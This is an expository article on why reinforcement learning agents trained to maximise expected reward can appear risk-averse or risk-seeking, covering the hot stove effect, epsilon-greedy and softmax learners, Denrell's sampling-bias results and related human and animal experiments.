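# Apparent risk attitudes of reinforcement learning agents trained on noisy rewards

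## What it means for a learning agent to have a risk attitude

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its rewards. The standard training goal is to maximise expected reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. This goal does not depend on how much rewards vary around the average. Even so, agents trained towards it sometimes avoid actions with variable rewards, as a cautious investor would, and sometimes favour them, as a gambler would.

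A risk attitude is a systematic preference between options that depends on the spread or shape of their payoffs and not only on their means. Here, an agent prefers A to B if it picks A more often when both are on offer, which implies nothing about what happens inside the agent. The attitude is apparent if it shows in behaviour although the stated training objective is expected reward. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take the usual labels from economics. A risk-neutral agent chooses the option with the highest expected reward, a risk-averse agent accepts a lower expected reward for more certainty, and a risk-seeking agent chooses a less certain option whose reward may be higher.

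### How the agents learn

At every step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The agent's policy gives the probability that it picks each available action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects from some point onwards, often with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

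The simplest setting is a bandit, a decision problem with one situation and several actions (often called "arms"), each with its own reward distribution. The agent's choices don't affect what it can do later, so it only has to learn which action gives the best rewards.

Many agents do this by keeping a value estimate for each action, a running guess at what the action pays. After each reward the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

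new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The fraction α is the learning rate. If the estimate is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, a reward of 0 lowers the estimate to 9 and a reward of 100 raises it to 19. If α is one divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action, the estimate is the average of the rewards so far.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never learn that one of its low estimates was wrong. It therefore needs to explore, which means trying other actions. Under the ε-greedy rule, a common and crude way to explore, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. With two actions and ε at 0.1, it takes the action with the highest estimate 95% of the time, because half of the random picks also land on that action.

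Q-learning applies the same idea to problems with many states. It keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action, and moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent visits each pair infinitely often (*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, 2026) and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. No real training run meets the first condition.

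Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the procedure as gradient ascent with a small step size, or learning rate. Each update shifts the policy's parameters a little in the direction that increases expected return. The agent has to estimate this direction from the rewards it happens to receive. Roughly, an action becomes more probable after a reward above the usual level and less probable after a reward below it.

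All these methods share an objective that depends only on the mean rewards. Shen and colleagues note that replacing each random reward in a standard decision problem with its average for that state and action leaves the same policies optimal. A risk attitude in such an agent therefore cannot come from the objective as written.

### A sure 5 against a one-in-ten chance of 100

Suppose an agent faces a bandit with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 5. The risky action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

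| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff | 5 | 10 |
| Median payoff | 5 | 0 |
| Most common payoff (mode) | 5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 30 |

The squared distance from the mean is 90² one time in ten and 10² nine times in ten, which gives a variance of 900 and a standard deviation of 30. An agent that maximises expected reward should take the risky option every time. If it always took the safe option instead, it would earn about 5,000 less reward over a thousand choices.

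If the agent settles on the safe option, it might be minimising variance. It might also be following the median or the mode, since both are 5 for the safe option and 0 for the risky one, or it may not yet have seen a payoff of 100. The choice alone fits all of these explanations, and "risk-averse" is only one description of it. Changing the odds can help distinguish them. If the chance of the 100 rises to 0.6, the median and the mode of the risky option both rise to 100, and its standard deviation grows to 49. An agent that minimises variance then stays with the 5, while an agent that follows the median or the mode switches.

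A natural measure of such an attitude is the risk premium, the extra mean payoff a variable option must offer before the agent picks it as often as a safe one. The risky option here already offers 5 more on average, so an agent that mostly takes the sure 5 has a risk premium above 5.

### Objectives that put a price on spread

Some researchers deliberately give an agent an explicit risk-sensitive objective, which is a training goal that itself rewards or penalises spread. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this work with classical reinforcement learning, which maximises only the expected sum of rewards. Three such risk-sensitive objectives recur in the literature, and the running example shows what each does.

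The mean-minus-variance criterion scores an option as its mean minus c times its variance. The risky option scores 10 − 900c and the safe option scores 5, so the safe option ranks higher when c exceeds 1/180, or about 0.006.

Exponential utility replaces each payoff x by e^(λx), averages, and converts the result back into payoff units by taking the logarithm and dividing by λ. A negative λ penalises spread and a positive λ rewards it. At λ = −0.01 the risky option is worth about 6.5 and still beats the sure 5, while at λ = −0.02 it is worth about 4.5 and loses. For λ close to zero the objective is approximately the mean plus λ/2 times the variance. (Shen and colleagues print this approximation without the factor of one half; the matching penalty in Vadori and colleagues has it, correctly.)

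Conditional value at risk is the mean of the worst X% of outcomes, for some chosen X. The risky option pays 0 in 90% of cases, so it scores 0 for any X up to 90. It scores higher than the sure 5 only when X is above about 95.

The goal of an ordinary ε-greedy, Q-learning or policy gradient agent contains no c, λ or chosen share. If the agent behaves as though its goal contained one, something other than the stated goal is responsible.

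In problems with more than one state, it also matters which kind of variation an objective penalises. Vadori and colleagues give an example with two states, each equally likely at every step. One policy receives a reward of exactly 2 in the first state and exactly 10 in the second. The other receives 4 in the first state and 8 in the second, plus some zero-mean noise in both. Both average 6 per step. An agent following the first policy always knows what reward its next action will bring, yet the variance of its reward is 16 per step, against 4 plus the variance of the noise for the other policy. A penalty on total variance therefore favours the noisy policy as long as the noise is small. Vadori and colleagues instead split the return into a part that varies because the agent moves between states and a part that varies because the reward is uncertain at the moment of choice, and penalise only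 the second part. A single bandit choice involves only reward uncertainty, which is one reason to study risk attitudes in bandits first.

### Objective, algorithm and policy

When an agent keeps taking the safe option, the cause may be its objective, the algorithm that trained it, or the policy that training produced.

The objective is the easiest to inspect, since someone wrote it down. The learning algorithm is harder to inspect, and its rules for updating and exploring can skew choices towards or away from risk even when the objective is risk-neutral. For example, if an ε-greedy agent has so far drawn only zeros from the risky option, it wrongly estimates that option's value as 0, so taking the sure 5 maximises its estimated reward.

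The finished policy can face options that never came up in training. For example, a neural network might learn to choose between gambles in a set where every option with a possible payoff of 0 also had a low mean. A network that compares means and a network that avoids zeros would earn the same reward on that set. In the running example, the first would take the risky option and the second would take the 5.

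Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a general argument for distinguishing the objective from the policy. Suppose a person trains an agent by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Even if the agent learns that the button does this, Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, because training has strengthened computations about rubbish, and the agent will use those to judge the plan of pressing the button. On this account, reward shapes a policy but need not become its goal. Theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy assume that the agent explores everything, but a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

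A training objective that is indifferent to the spread of rewards does not guarantee a risk-neutral policy, because the policy may be tracking something that was only correlated with reward during training.

Turner meant the argument for policy gradient methods that work without a model of the environment, and it does not apply to everything that people call reinforcement learning. Some systems do optimise reward, or an estimate of it. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches ahead for moves with a high estimated chance of winning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates several answers and the system returns the one that gets the highest reward from a scoring model.

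Even policy gradient training can produce a network that adapts to reward by itself. For example, a two-armed bandit might pay only on the left arm until the arms swap. A simple network without inputs learns to pull left and keeps doing so after the swap until further training changes its behavior. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can receive its own past rewards as input. After training on many swaps, it can change arms after a few failures without further parameter updates. Language models weaken the argument at another point because they are pretrained on text about reward, so reinforcement learning has reward-related computations to strengthen from the start.

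Whether a policy pursues reward depends on the system. The bandit agents with value estimates pursue it by construction, so an apparent risk attitude in them must come from how they form their estimates and how they explore. In a large trained network, it could also arise because the policy pursues something other than reward.

### Risk aversion as a property of an algorithm

Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, place the attitude in the learning algorithm and define it by long-run choices. An algorithm, for them, is any rule that turns the history of actions and rewards into probabilities for the next action. Their definitions concern what happens to those probabilities as the number of rounds grows without limit:

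- An algorithm is risk-neutral if any two actions with the same mean end up equally probable.
- It is risk-averse if, of two actions with the same mean, the less risky one ends up more probable.
- It is perfectly risk-averse if it ends up choosing one action with probability one whenever that action beats each of the others, either by a higher mean or by being less risky in the sense below.

"Less risky" stands for second-order stochastic dominance. One option dominates another in this sense if everybody who likes more money and has no taste for gambling would find it at least as good. The formal version requires that its expected utility be at least as high for every concave, non-decreasing utility function, and strictly higher for some. Between options with the same mean this comes down to something simple: the dominated option pays like the dominant one with extra zero-mean scatter on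 top. A sure 10, for example, dominates the risky option of the running example. Many pairs have no ranking at all. The sure 5 and the risky option are such a pair, because a person who is neutral about risk takes the higher mean and a sufficiently cautious person takes the 5. (Readers who consult the earlier version, Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, should know that its formal definition of risk aversion has the dominance sign the wrong way round, against its own explanation in words.)

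The definition of neutrality is strict enough to exclude a rule that always breaks ties in favour of the first option on a list, even though that rule ignores spread. But it is loose in another respect, because the probabilities are taken over repeated runs of the algorithm. An algorithm can therefore count as neutral if half of its runs settle permanently on one option and half on the other.

The more serious limit is that risk matters in these definitions only when options have equal means. In the running example the means are 5 and 10, so even an algorithm that is perfectly risk-averse in this sense ends up taking the risky option with probability one. The definitions describe how an algorithm breaks ties. When the means are equal, every choice maximises expected reward, so an algorithm that always takes the sure option gives up no expected reward. Haupt and Narayanan's proof that ε-greedy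 is perfectly risk-averse under certain conditions therefore establishes a real regularity in its behaviour, but does not show that it gives up any reward in the long run. Whether an agent's caution reduces its reward, and for how long, depends on how it chooses between options with unequal means, and the risk premium is the relevant measure there.

### Noise in the outcome and noise in the reward

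The 2022 and 2026 versions of Haupt and Narayanan's paper share a central theorem but illustrate it with different kinds of noise. In the 2022 version, the agent pulls a lever and wins or loses 1 with equal probability. This is outcome noise, meaning that the action's actual result is random. In the 2026 version, a recommendation system highlights a product and receives +1 or −1 as an inaccurate reading of how well the product suits the customer. This is measurement noise, or randomness in the reward signal that does not reflect any difference in outcome.

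The learning rule receives only a number, whether the noise is in the outcome or in the measurement. Suppose an option is always worth 10, but a faulty meter reports 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The agent receives the same stream of rewards as from the risky option in the running example, so it will treat the two alike. The difference matters to the people who use the agent. Avoiding outcome noise gives them a steadier result, which they may well want, whereas avoiding measurement noise does nothing for them and penalises options for being hard to measure. Haupt and Narayanan give the example of a platform that has more accurate data about its own brand than about its rivals'. A risk-averse algorithm will favour the platform's brand even if the expected value to customers is the same.

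We can make sense of measurement noise by treating rewards as evidence of value. De Font Reaulx proposes a decision problem in which a hidden parameter determines what is valuable and reward signals are observations of that parameter. The standard problem is a special case. Because this framework distinguishes reward from value, we can ask how the errors in reward behave over repeated observations.

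Fresh noise is redrawn for each reward. The faulty meter produces fresh noise with a standard deviation of 30, so the average of 100 readings is typically off by about 3, and the average of 900 readings by about 1. A frozen error is a fixed mistake in the reward source. If a different meter always reads 7 for an option worth 10, the average stays at 7 however many readings are taken. An automatic grader that always gives the same wrong mark to the same answer also has a frozen error.

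The bias of a noisy reward is its average error, which is zero if the errors cancel on average. Fresh noise can be biased. If a meter's readings scatter around 12 for an option worth 10, more data will give a more precise estimate of 12. If every option in a bandit has the same bias, their ranking stays the same and the agent's choice does not suffer. If the bias differs between options, the agent may learn to choose the wrong one. It may also appear to have a risk attitude when it only prefers the less variable option because that option's meter overstates its reward by more. Frozen errors can cancel across a large collection of options even though the error for each option never changes.

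Adding fresh zero-mean noise to each reward does not change the objective, which depends only on mean rewards. But the noise averages out of an agent's estimate of an option only while the agent keeps trying that option, and how long it keeps trying depends on the rewards it has already received.

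## Why dropping an option after bad luck looks like risk aversion

When an agent learns from its own choices, those choices determine how much evidence it gets about each option. If an option's rewards are low by bad luck, the agent takes it less often and gathers little evidence to correct its low estimate. If the rewards are high by good luck, the agent keeps taking the option, and later rewards bring the estimate back down. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, which is known as the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's story, retold in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*, of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided even cold ones.

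An option that always pays the same has no unlucky draws, so only variable options can be dropped after bad luck. Suppose an agent in the running example tries each option once and then always takes the one with the higher average so far. Nine times in ten, the risky option pays 0 on the first try, and the agent takes the sure 5 forever. If the risky option pays 100 first, its average falls below 5 only after twenty zeros in a row, which has a probability of 12%.

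### From March's simulations to Denrell's theory

In 1996, James March simulated three kinds of learning model from psychology. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011) report in *Learning and Risk Aversion* that in most simulations of this type, learners chose a guaranteed payoff more often than a risky one when the payoffs were gains. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) applied this idea to people and organisations, which often seem averse to risk and change. They argued that repeating whatever has worked so far can produce this behaviour, which is usually attributed to a trait such as a dislike of uncertainty.

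In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Jerker Denrell showed formally that a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure payoff to an uncertain one with the same mean and a symmetric distribution, even if it follows an optimal learning policy. This happens because an optimal learner has to stop experimenting at some point. At first it tries the uncertain option, which might be better, because it can always go back to the sure one. After enough poor draws, the chance of finding something better no longer justifies another try. The learner then takes the sure payoff and gets no new information that could change its estimate of the uncertain option. Learners that stop this way have made the best use of what they saw, so an apparent risk attitude is not in itself evidence of bad learning.

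Whether learners appear risk-averse or risk-seeking depends on the shape of the payoff distribution. Denrell found that risk-seeking behaviour can emerge if the uncertain option has negative skew, so that it usually pays slightly more than its mean and occasionally pays much less. For example, an option that pays 6 with probability 0.95 and −14 with probability 0.05 has a mean of 5. After ten tries, about 60% of learners have seen only sixes and estimate the option at 6, so they prefer it to a sure 5.

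The theory also implies that learners take more risks if they can see forgone payoffs, the rewards they would have received from the option they did not choose. An agent that sees these payoffs keeps correcting its estimate of an option after it stops choosing that option.

### How large the effect is in the long run

For one common type of agent, the long-run preference has an exact formula. The agent has a constant learning rate α and chooses by the softmax rule, which makes an option more probable the further its estimate lies above the other's. If the safe option always pays s and the agent currently estimates the risky option at q, it takes the risky option with probability

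p(q) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(s − q)))

The parameter β controls how strongly the agent favours the option with the higher estimate. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always chooses that option.

Let the risky payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the agent took the risky option at every step, its estimate would fluctuate around μ with variance ασ²/(2 − α). The fluctuations never die out, because a constant learning rate always gives the latest rewards the same weight. But the estimate changes only when the agent takes the risky option, and at an estimate of q this takes 1/p(q) steps on average. Low estimates therefore last longer. The long-run share of risky choices is one divided by the average of these waiting times, which comes to

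share of risky choices = 1 / (1 + e^(β(s − μ) + αβ²σ²/(2(2 − α))))

The agent chooses the noisy option half the time when μ − s equals αβσ²/(2(2 − α)). This difference is the agent's risk premium, which grows with the learning rate α, with β and with the variance. The agent ends up choosing exactly like one that knows the true payoffs and applies the mean-minus-variance criterion with c = αβ/(2(2 − α)). The variance σ² includes measurement noise as well as outcome noise.

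In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) studied a task in which the safe option pays 1 and the risky one has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. They cite Denrell's 2007 result that the learner in this task is indifferent when β = (2 − α)/α, and the formula above gives the same boundary. The table compares some of the learner's long-run shares of risky choices with those of a softmax agent that knows both means.

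| Learning rate α | β | Learner's share of risky choices | Share if it knew the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 78% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 90% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1% | 97% |

The agent loses little with the low learning rate. With the high one, a few bad draws can pull the estimate far below 1, and the agent with β = 7 then almost never tries the option again.

The same reasoning applies to payoffs that are not normally distributed. In the running example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the agent takes the risky option 43% of the time at β = 0.5 and only 11% of the time at β = 1. If its choices were based on the true means, it would take the risky option 92% and 99% of the time, respectively. The agent permanently loses expected reward, and it loses more when its choices follow its estimates more closely.

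When the means are equal, the softmax agent never takes the risky option more than half the time in the long run, even if the payoffs are skewed. It therefore cannot develop a lasting preference for an option like the one that mostly pays 6. An agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate can prefer the risky one until the loss occurs.

### Taking fewer samples is enough

Most learning agents keep exploring and never abandon an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to learners that sample an option less after poor results without dropping it. In his main example, the learner first draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and if it is negative, it draws only one more. It then averages all the payoffs.

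If a learner's first two draws average 1, they sum to 2. The next ten draws add nothing on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two draws average −1, the learner draws only once more, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start shifts the final average four times as much as a good start of the same size. Across all learners, the expected final average is −0.141, although the true mean is 0.

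In general, let the learner draw k payoffs first, then h more if their average exceeds a threshold c, and l more otherwise. For normal payoffs with mean 0, Denrell's formula is

expected final average = −σ√k (h − l) e^(−c²k/(2σ²)) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

The bias grows with the standard deviation σ. In the example, raising σ to 5 makes the bias −0.705, five times as large as before. A constant payoff has no bias, so a learner that compares the two averages tends to favour the constant payoff. If the learner instead draws more samples after a bad start (l greater than h), the formula gives a positive bias, and the learner tends to overrate the option.

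Denrell also reports that 58.7% of learners end with a negative average when σ is 1, and 58.3% when σ is 5. The two shares should be equal, because multiplying every payoff by five does not change the sign of any average. The exact value is 58.5%, so the difference is presumably simulation error.

The bias is downward even when payoffs are not normal and there is no single threshold. Denrell proves that the final average is too low in expectation whenever the size of the second sample strictly increases with the first average. The expected error equals the covariance between the sum of the first k payoffs and the reciprocal of the total number of draws. This covariance is negative because a higher first sum leads to more draws, and so to a smaller reciprocal. He proves the same for learners that give recent payoffs more weight. For plain averages, the bias disappears as the number of samples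 grows, so it mainly affects agents that have sampled an option only a few times.

### Rational beliefs can still be mostly too low

A learner might avoid the problem by trusting small samples less, as a Bayesian learner does. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the option's possible means, and updates it after each payoff using Bayes' rule. Denrell shows that such learners have no bias on average, because their final beliefs, averaged over all learners and all the means they might face, equal the mean of the prior.

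Even so, most of them end up with a belief below the prior mean if they take more samples after a good start. Denrell repeated the two-stage example with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. With noise of variance 1 in the payoffs, 53.4% of Bayesian learners finished with a negative belief. With more noise the figure was 57.7%. (He gives the variance for the second case as 5, but 57.7% is the exact result for a standard deviation of 5. A variance of 5 gives 55.9%.)

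The pessimistic learners have seen fewer payoffs than the optimistic ones, so their beliefs stay closer to the prior, while the optimists can hold more extreme beliefs. The learners' beliefs are still right on average because the mild pessimists outnumber the strong optimists. If all of them could choose between the option and a sure payoff of 0, most would take the sure payoff, so an observer who counted choices would see risk aversion.

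### Learning rules that favour safe options directly

Some learning rules adjust choice probabilities directly, without estimating what each option pays. Oyarzun and Sarin worked out which of these rules are risk-averse in the short run. They call a rule monotonically risk-averse if, whatever the payoff distributions, the probability of choosing one of the safest options never falls in expectation from one step to the next. An option is one of the safest if it second-order stochastically dominates all the others. Haupt and Narayanan's definition instead concerns the limit of many steps.

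A rule has this property exactly when it meets two conditions:

- If all options have the same payoff distribution, the rule does not shift probability between them in expectation.
- The new probability of each option that the agent did not take is a convex function of the payoff it received, so that its graph curves upwards.

Under the second condition, the probability of the option the agent took is a concave function of its payoff, so each extra unit of payoff raises that probability by less than the one before. A large win therefore cannot fully make up for several small disappointments, and a steady payoff raises the probability more on average than a variable one with the same mean.

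In the Roth–Erev rule, which economists often use to model learning in games, every option has an attraction score. The agent chooses options with probability proportional to their scores, and each payoff adds to the score of the option that gave it. Suppose both options in the running example start with a score of 10. If the agent takes the safe option, the probability of choosing it again rises to 15/25, or 60%. If the agent takes the risky option, the probability of choosing that one again stays at 50% after a zero and rises to 110/120, or 92%, after a win, for an average of only 54%. Averaged over both choices, the probability of choosing the safe option rises from 50% to about 53% in one step, although the risky option pays twice as much on average.

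The Cross rule avoids this. It raises the chosen option's probability by a share of its remaining distance to 1, and that share is proportional to the payoff. Every unit of payoff therefore counts equally, and Oyarzun and Sarin classify the rule as risk-neutral. With the payoffs divided by 100 to fit the rule's range, the safe option's probability falls from 50% to 48.75% in the first step.

Oyarzun and Sarin also show that slowed-down versions of a risk-averse rule settle on the safest options with high probability, provided that the rule's response to risk does not fade to zero over time. The Roth–Erev rule may fail this condition, because each new payoff moves the probabilities less as the scores accumulate. March's models that average past payoffs, like other rules based on value estimates, fall outside the short-run theory because they do not meet the first condition. Even if every option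 always pays the same amount, they shift probability while their estimates are still approaching that amount. For such rules, simulations that favour the safe option do not establish a general tendency, because the result would not hold for some other payoff distributions.

Burgos (2002), in *Learning to deal with risk*, simulated two families of learning rules, including Roth and Erev's. His learners chose repeatedly between options with equal means but different spreads. On average they made risk-averse choices, more strongly for gains than for losses, and much more often when one option was certain. People show similar patterns, which learning might explain. But the Roth–Erev result follows partly from the shape of the update, and these simulations cannot separate that cause from the loss of information in the hot stove effect.

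Adaptive learning can also reduce risk aversion. *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) describes a process in which the agent is always risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses in the short run, but eventually learns to make risk-neutral choices.

### Evidence from people and birds

*The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches* (Ilan, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment close to the running example, in which house sparrows searched for millet seeds in small wells. Wells with green sand held about 80 seeds with probability 0.1 and were otherwise empty, while wells with yellow sand always held one seed. Green wells therefore held about eight times as many seeds on average. Some sparrows came to prefer them, but others developed a significant preference for yellow. Chance differences in what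 the birds found while searching explained the split. Whether a bird mostly searched for itself or joined others at their finds made no difference, and seeds it got by joining had no comparable influence on its preference. This fits the hot stove effect well, since the birds faced the same odds and differed in their luck. The sparrows that avoided green sand still got some of its seeds by joining birds that preferred it.

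Field evidence on people is harder to interpret. *Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell's summary of the research, cites Dittmar and Duchin's finding that executives whose earlier employers had gone bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later ran their firms with less debt and less investment. These executives may have stopped sampling risky strategies, as the theory suggests, but a bankruptcy could also change how much a person dislikes risk.

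Showing people the forgone payoffs is a more direct test because it gives them the information they would otherwise lack. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, the payoffs changed during the task, and participants saw either the payoffs of all options or only that of the option they took. If missing information were the only obstacle, participants with full information would adapt equally well to improvements and deteriorations. In the second part of the task, they picked the better option 52% of the time after an improvement and 64% after a deterioration, compared with 44% and 67% for participants with partial information. The gap was about half as large with full information, which is consistent with a hot stove effect, but the rest needs another explanation.

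Toyokawa and Gaissmaier asked whether other people's choices could counteract the effect. Their simulated learners based each choice on both their own estimates and the rest of the group's choices, without seeing what the others earned. Moderate copying made the group take the better, risky option more often. In a simplified version of the model, learners who are disappointed with the risky option move to the safe one and seldom leave. If learners move to their preferred option with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.2, most of the population ends up at the safe option unless more than 78% of those at the risky option have a good experience there. Copying brings some disappointed learners back to the risky option, where they get new evidence about it. Once the risky option has a majority, copying increases its lead. But heavy copying of the majority can lock the group into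 whichever option it happened to start with.

They then tested 185 people alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. The participants in groups gave others' choices a weight of roughly 10%. In simulations of the model fitted to these data, participants took more risks in groups than alone in the three tasks where the risky option was better on average. In a fourth task, where the risky option was worse on average, copying also increased risk taking for some learners, but apparently by less.

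In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert (2009) studied choices between options whose payoffs change over time, whether or not anybody takes them. In two experiments, the typical participant did not learn to become risk-averse, which they say contradicts the hot stove effect. Participants repeated a risky choice more often after a win than after a loss. But they were still more likely to choose the risky option after losing on it than after choosing the safe option.

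### What could reconcile the findings

The effect depends on how readily a learner gives up an option. Biele and colleagues' participants often stayed with the risky option after a loss, which gave them more chances to correct a low estimate. But the same inertia kept them at the safe option once they were there, so inertia alone would not remove the effect. In a restless bandit, learners have another reason to return to an option, because a past loss may be a poor guide to its current reward. Biele and colleagues explain their results with a model in which people recall a small sample of past experiences from situations like the present one, so a bad draw need not lower the option's value in every situation.

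Many people may also learn too slowly, or explore too much, for the effect to be visible. When Toyokawa and Gaissmaier fitted their model to the 45 people who worked alone on the task with one safe and one risky option, the mean learning rate was 0.11 and the mean β was 1.5. For payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, the formula above then gives a risk premium of only about 0.04. Even at the upper ends of the credible intervals, 0.30 and 3.0, the premium is about 0.26. These estimates are rough because the experiment used different payoffs from the simulated task. Judging by them, a typical participant could look risk-neutral while a faster or less exploratory learner in the same group gets stuck on the safe option.

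Describing a typical participant can also hide a split like the one among the sparrows. If luck sends some learners to the safe option and others to the risky one, the group may look risk-neutral even though hardly any of its members are. Differences in how people learn have a similar effect. In *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences and a preliminary test*, people who learned more from good surprises than from bad ones took more risks.

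## Risk aversion in ε-greedy and Q-learning agents

A softmax agent tries an option less often the lower its estimate of that option's value. An ε-greedy agent explores at a rate that does not depend on its estimates, so it sometimes picks even the worst-looking option at random. Haupt and Narayanan proved that, when options have the same mean reward, these random picks do not correct unlucky starts enough to make the agent neutral about risk.

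### What the theorem claims

Theorem 1 in the January 2026 version of their paper concerns an agent that estimates each action by the plain average of its rewards so far. It has three conditions:

- The exploration rate shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. A rate of 1/t at step t qualifies.
- One of the actions with the highest mean always pays the same amount.
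- Every other action has a continuous and symmetric payoff distribution.

Under these conditions, the probability that the agent takes the constant action approaches one. The first condition keeps the agent sampling every action, so its averages converge and it gradually gives up actions with lower means. The theorem also requires the constant payoff to be zero, but only for convenience, since adding the same amount to every reward changes no comparison. The earlier version notes that the result also holds for an action that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability.

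The theorem is about actions tied for the highest mean reward. Haupt and Narayanan add that when two actions have equal means but are both worse than a third, an agent that takes one of the two almost certainly takes the safe one. This looks wrong, at least when exploration fades slowly, because the agent eventually takes the two worse actions only when it picks at random, and it then picks each equally often.

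### Why the agent spends its time on the safe side

Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0 and the risky action's rewards have a mean of 0. The agent prefers the risky action when the average reward it has received from that action is above 0, which is true exactly when the total of those rewards is above 0. The agent's preference therefore depends only on this total, which moves up or down at random each time the agent takes the risky action.

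When the total is above zero, the risky action has the highest estimate, so it is the greedy choice and the agent takes it with probability 1 − ε/2. When the total is below zero, the agent takes the risky action only in random picks, with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, the total therefore moves in 95 out of 100 rounds when it is above zero and in 5 out of 100 when it is below. The payoffs favour neither direction, but the total spends most of its time below zero because it moves less often there.

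In their proof, Haupt and Narayanan consider how long ago the total last crossed zero. This time grows without limit because the total moves further from zero as payoffs accumulate. If the total is now above zero, it must have stayed there since that crossing. A symmetric random walk stays positive for n moves with probability about 1/√(πn), which tends to zero, and they conclude that the total is almost never above zero.

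This last step is incomplete, because the probability of staying below zero for n moves also tends to zero. If the bound were enough, the same conclusion would hold for an agent that picks at random in every round, but that agent's total is above zero half the time. A complete argument has to compare the probabilities of staying above and below zero. Take ε = 0.1 and a period of 1,000 rounds. A total that has just crossed upwards makes about 950 moves in this period and has a 1.8% chance of staying above zero throughout, while one that has just crossed downwards makes only about 50 moves and has an 8.0% chance of staying below. Crossings in the two directions are equally common, so about 19% of the totals that have not crossed for 1,000 rounds are above zero. As ε shrinks, totals below zero move even less often and this share falls to zero, as the theorem claims.

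### Constant exploration

Many agents keep exploring at a constant rate, which the theorem does not cover. But the comparison above gives the answer for this case too, because the result does not depend on the length of the period. In the long run, the probability that the risky action is the greedy choice is

√(ε/2) / (√(ε/2) + √(1 − ε/2))

Over many rounds, the running total behaves like oscillating Brownian motion, a continuous random movement that is more volatile on one side of zero than on the other. Keilson and Wellner (1978) worked out its main properties in *Oscillating Brownian Motion*. If its volatility is σ₊ above zero and σ₋ below, the long-run probability that it is above zero is σ₋/(σ₊ + σ₋). This follows from formulas in both *Statistical estimation of the Oscillating Brownian Motion* (Lejay and Pigato, 2017) and *On occupation times of one-dimensional diffusions* (Salminen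 and Stenlund, 2019). For the ε-greedy agent, σ₊ is proportional to √(1 − ε/2) and σ₋ to √(ε/2).

The agent also takes the risky action in some of its random picks. Including these, risky choices make up a fraction √(ε/2 × (1 − ε/2)) of all its choices.

| Exploration rate ε | Risky action is the greedy choice | Risky share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 30% |
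| 0.5 | 37% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

A risk-neutral agent would choose the risky action half the time. The less the agent explores, the further it falls short of this.

The formula does not include the standard deviation of the payoffs, so if the means are exactly equal, a small amount of noise in the risky action eventually has the same effect as a large amount. The softmax agent's risk premium, by contrast, grows with the variance. The shape of the payoff distribution does not matter in the long run either, as long as its variance is finite, because the sum of many payoffs is approximately normally distributed.

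These are averages over many runs, and single runs differ widely. Lejay and Pigato give the distribution of the share of time that the process spends above zero, and much of its mass lies near 0 and 1. At ε = 0.1, the risky action is the greedy choice less than 5% of the time in half of all runs, but more than half the time in 14% of runs and more than 90% of the time in about 5%. An observer who watched only one agent could therefore easily conclude that it likes risk. Longer runs have the same distribution, so one long run cannot replace many separate ones.

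### What the simulations add

Haupt and Narayanan also simulated the agent, with an exploration rate of 1/t and 100 independent runs for each case. The first simulation, which met the conditions of the theorem, had a safe action with a reward of 0 and two risky actions with rewards drawn uniformly from [−0.5, 0.5] and [−1, 1]. The agents soon chose the safe action almost every time.

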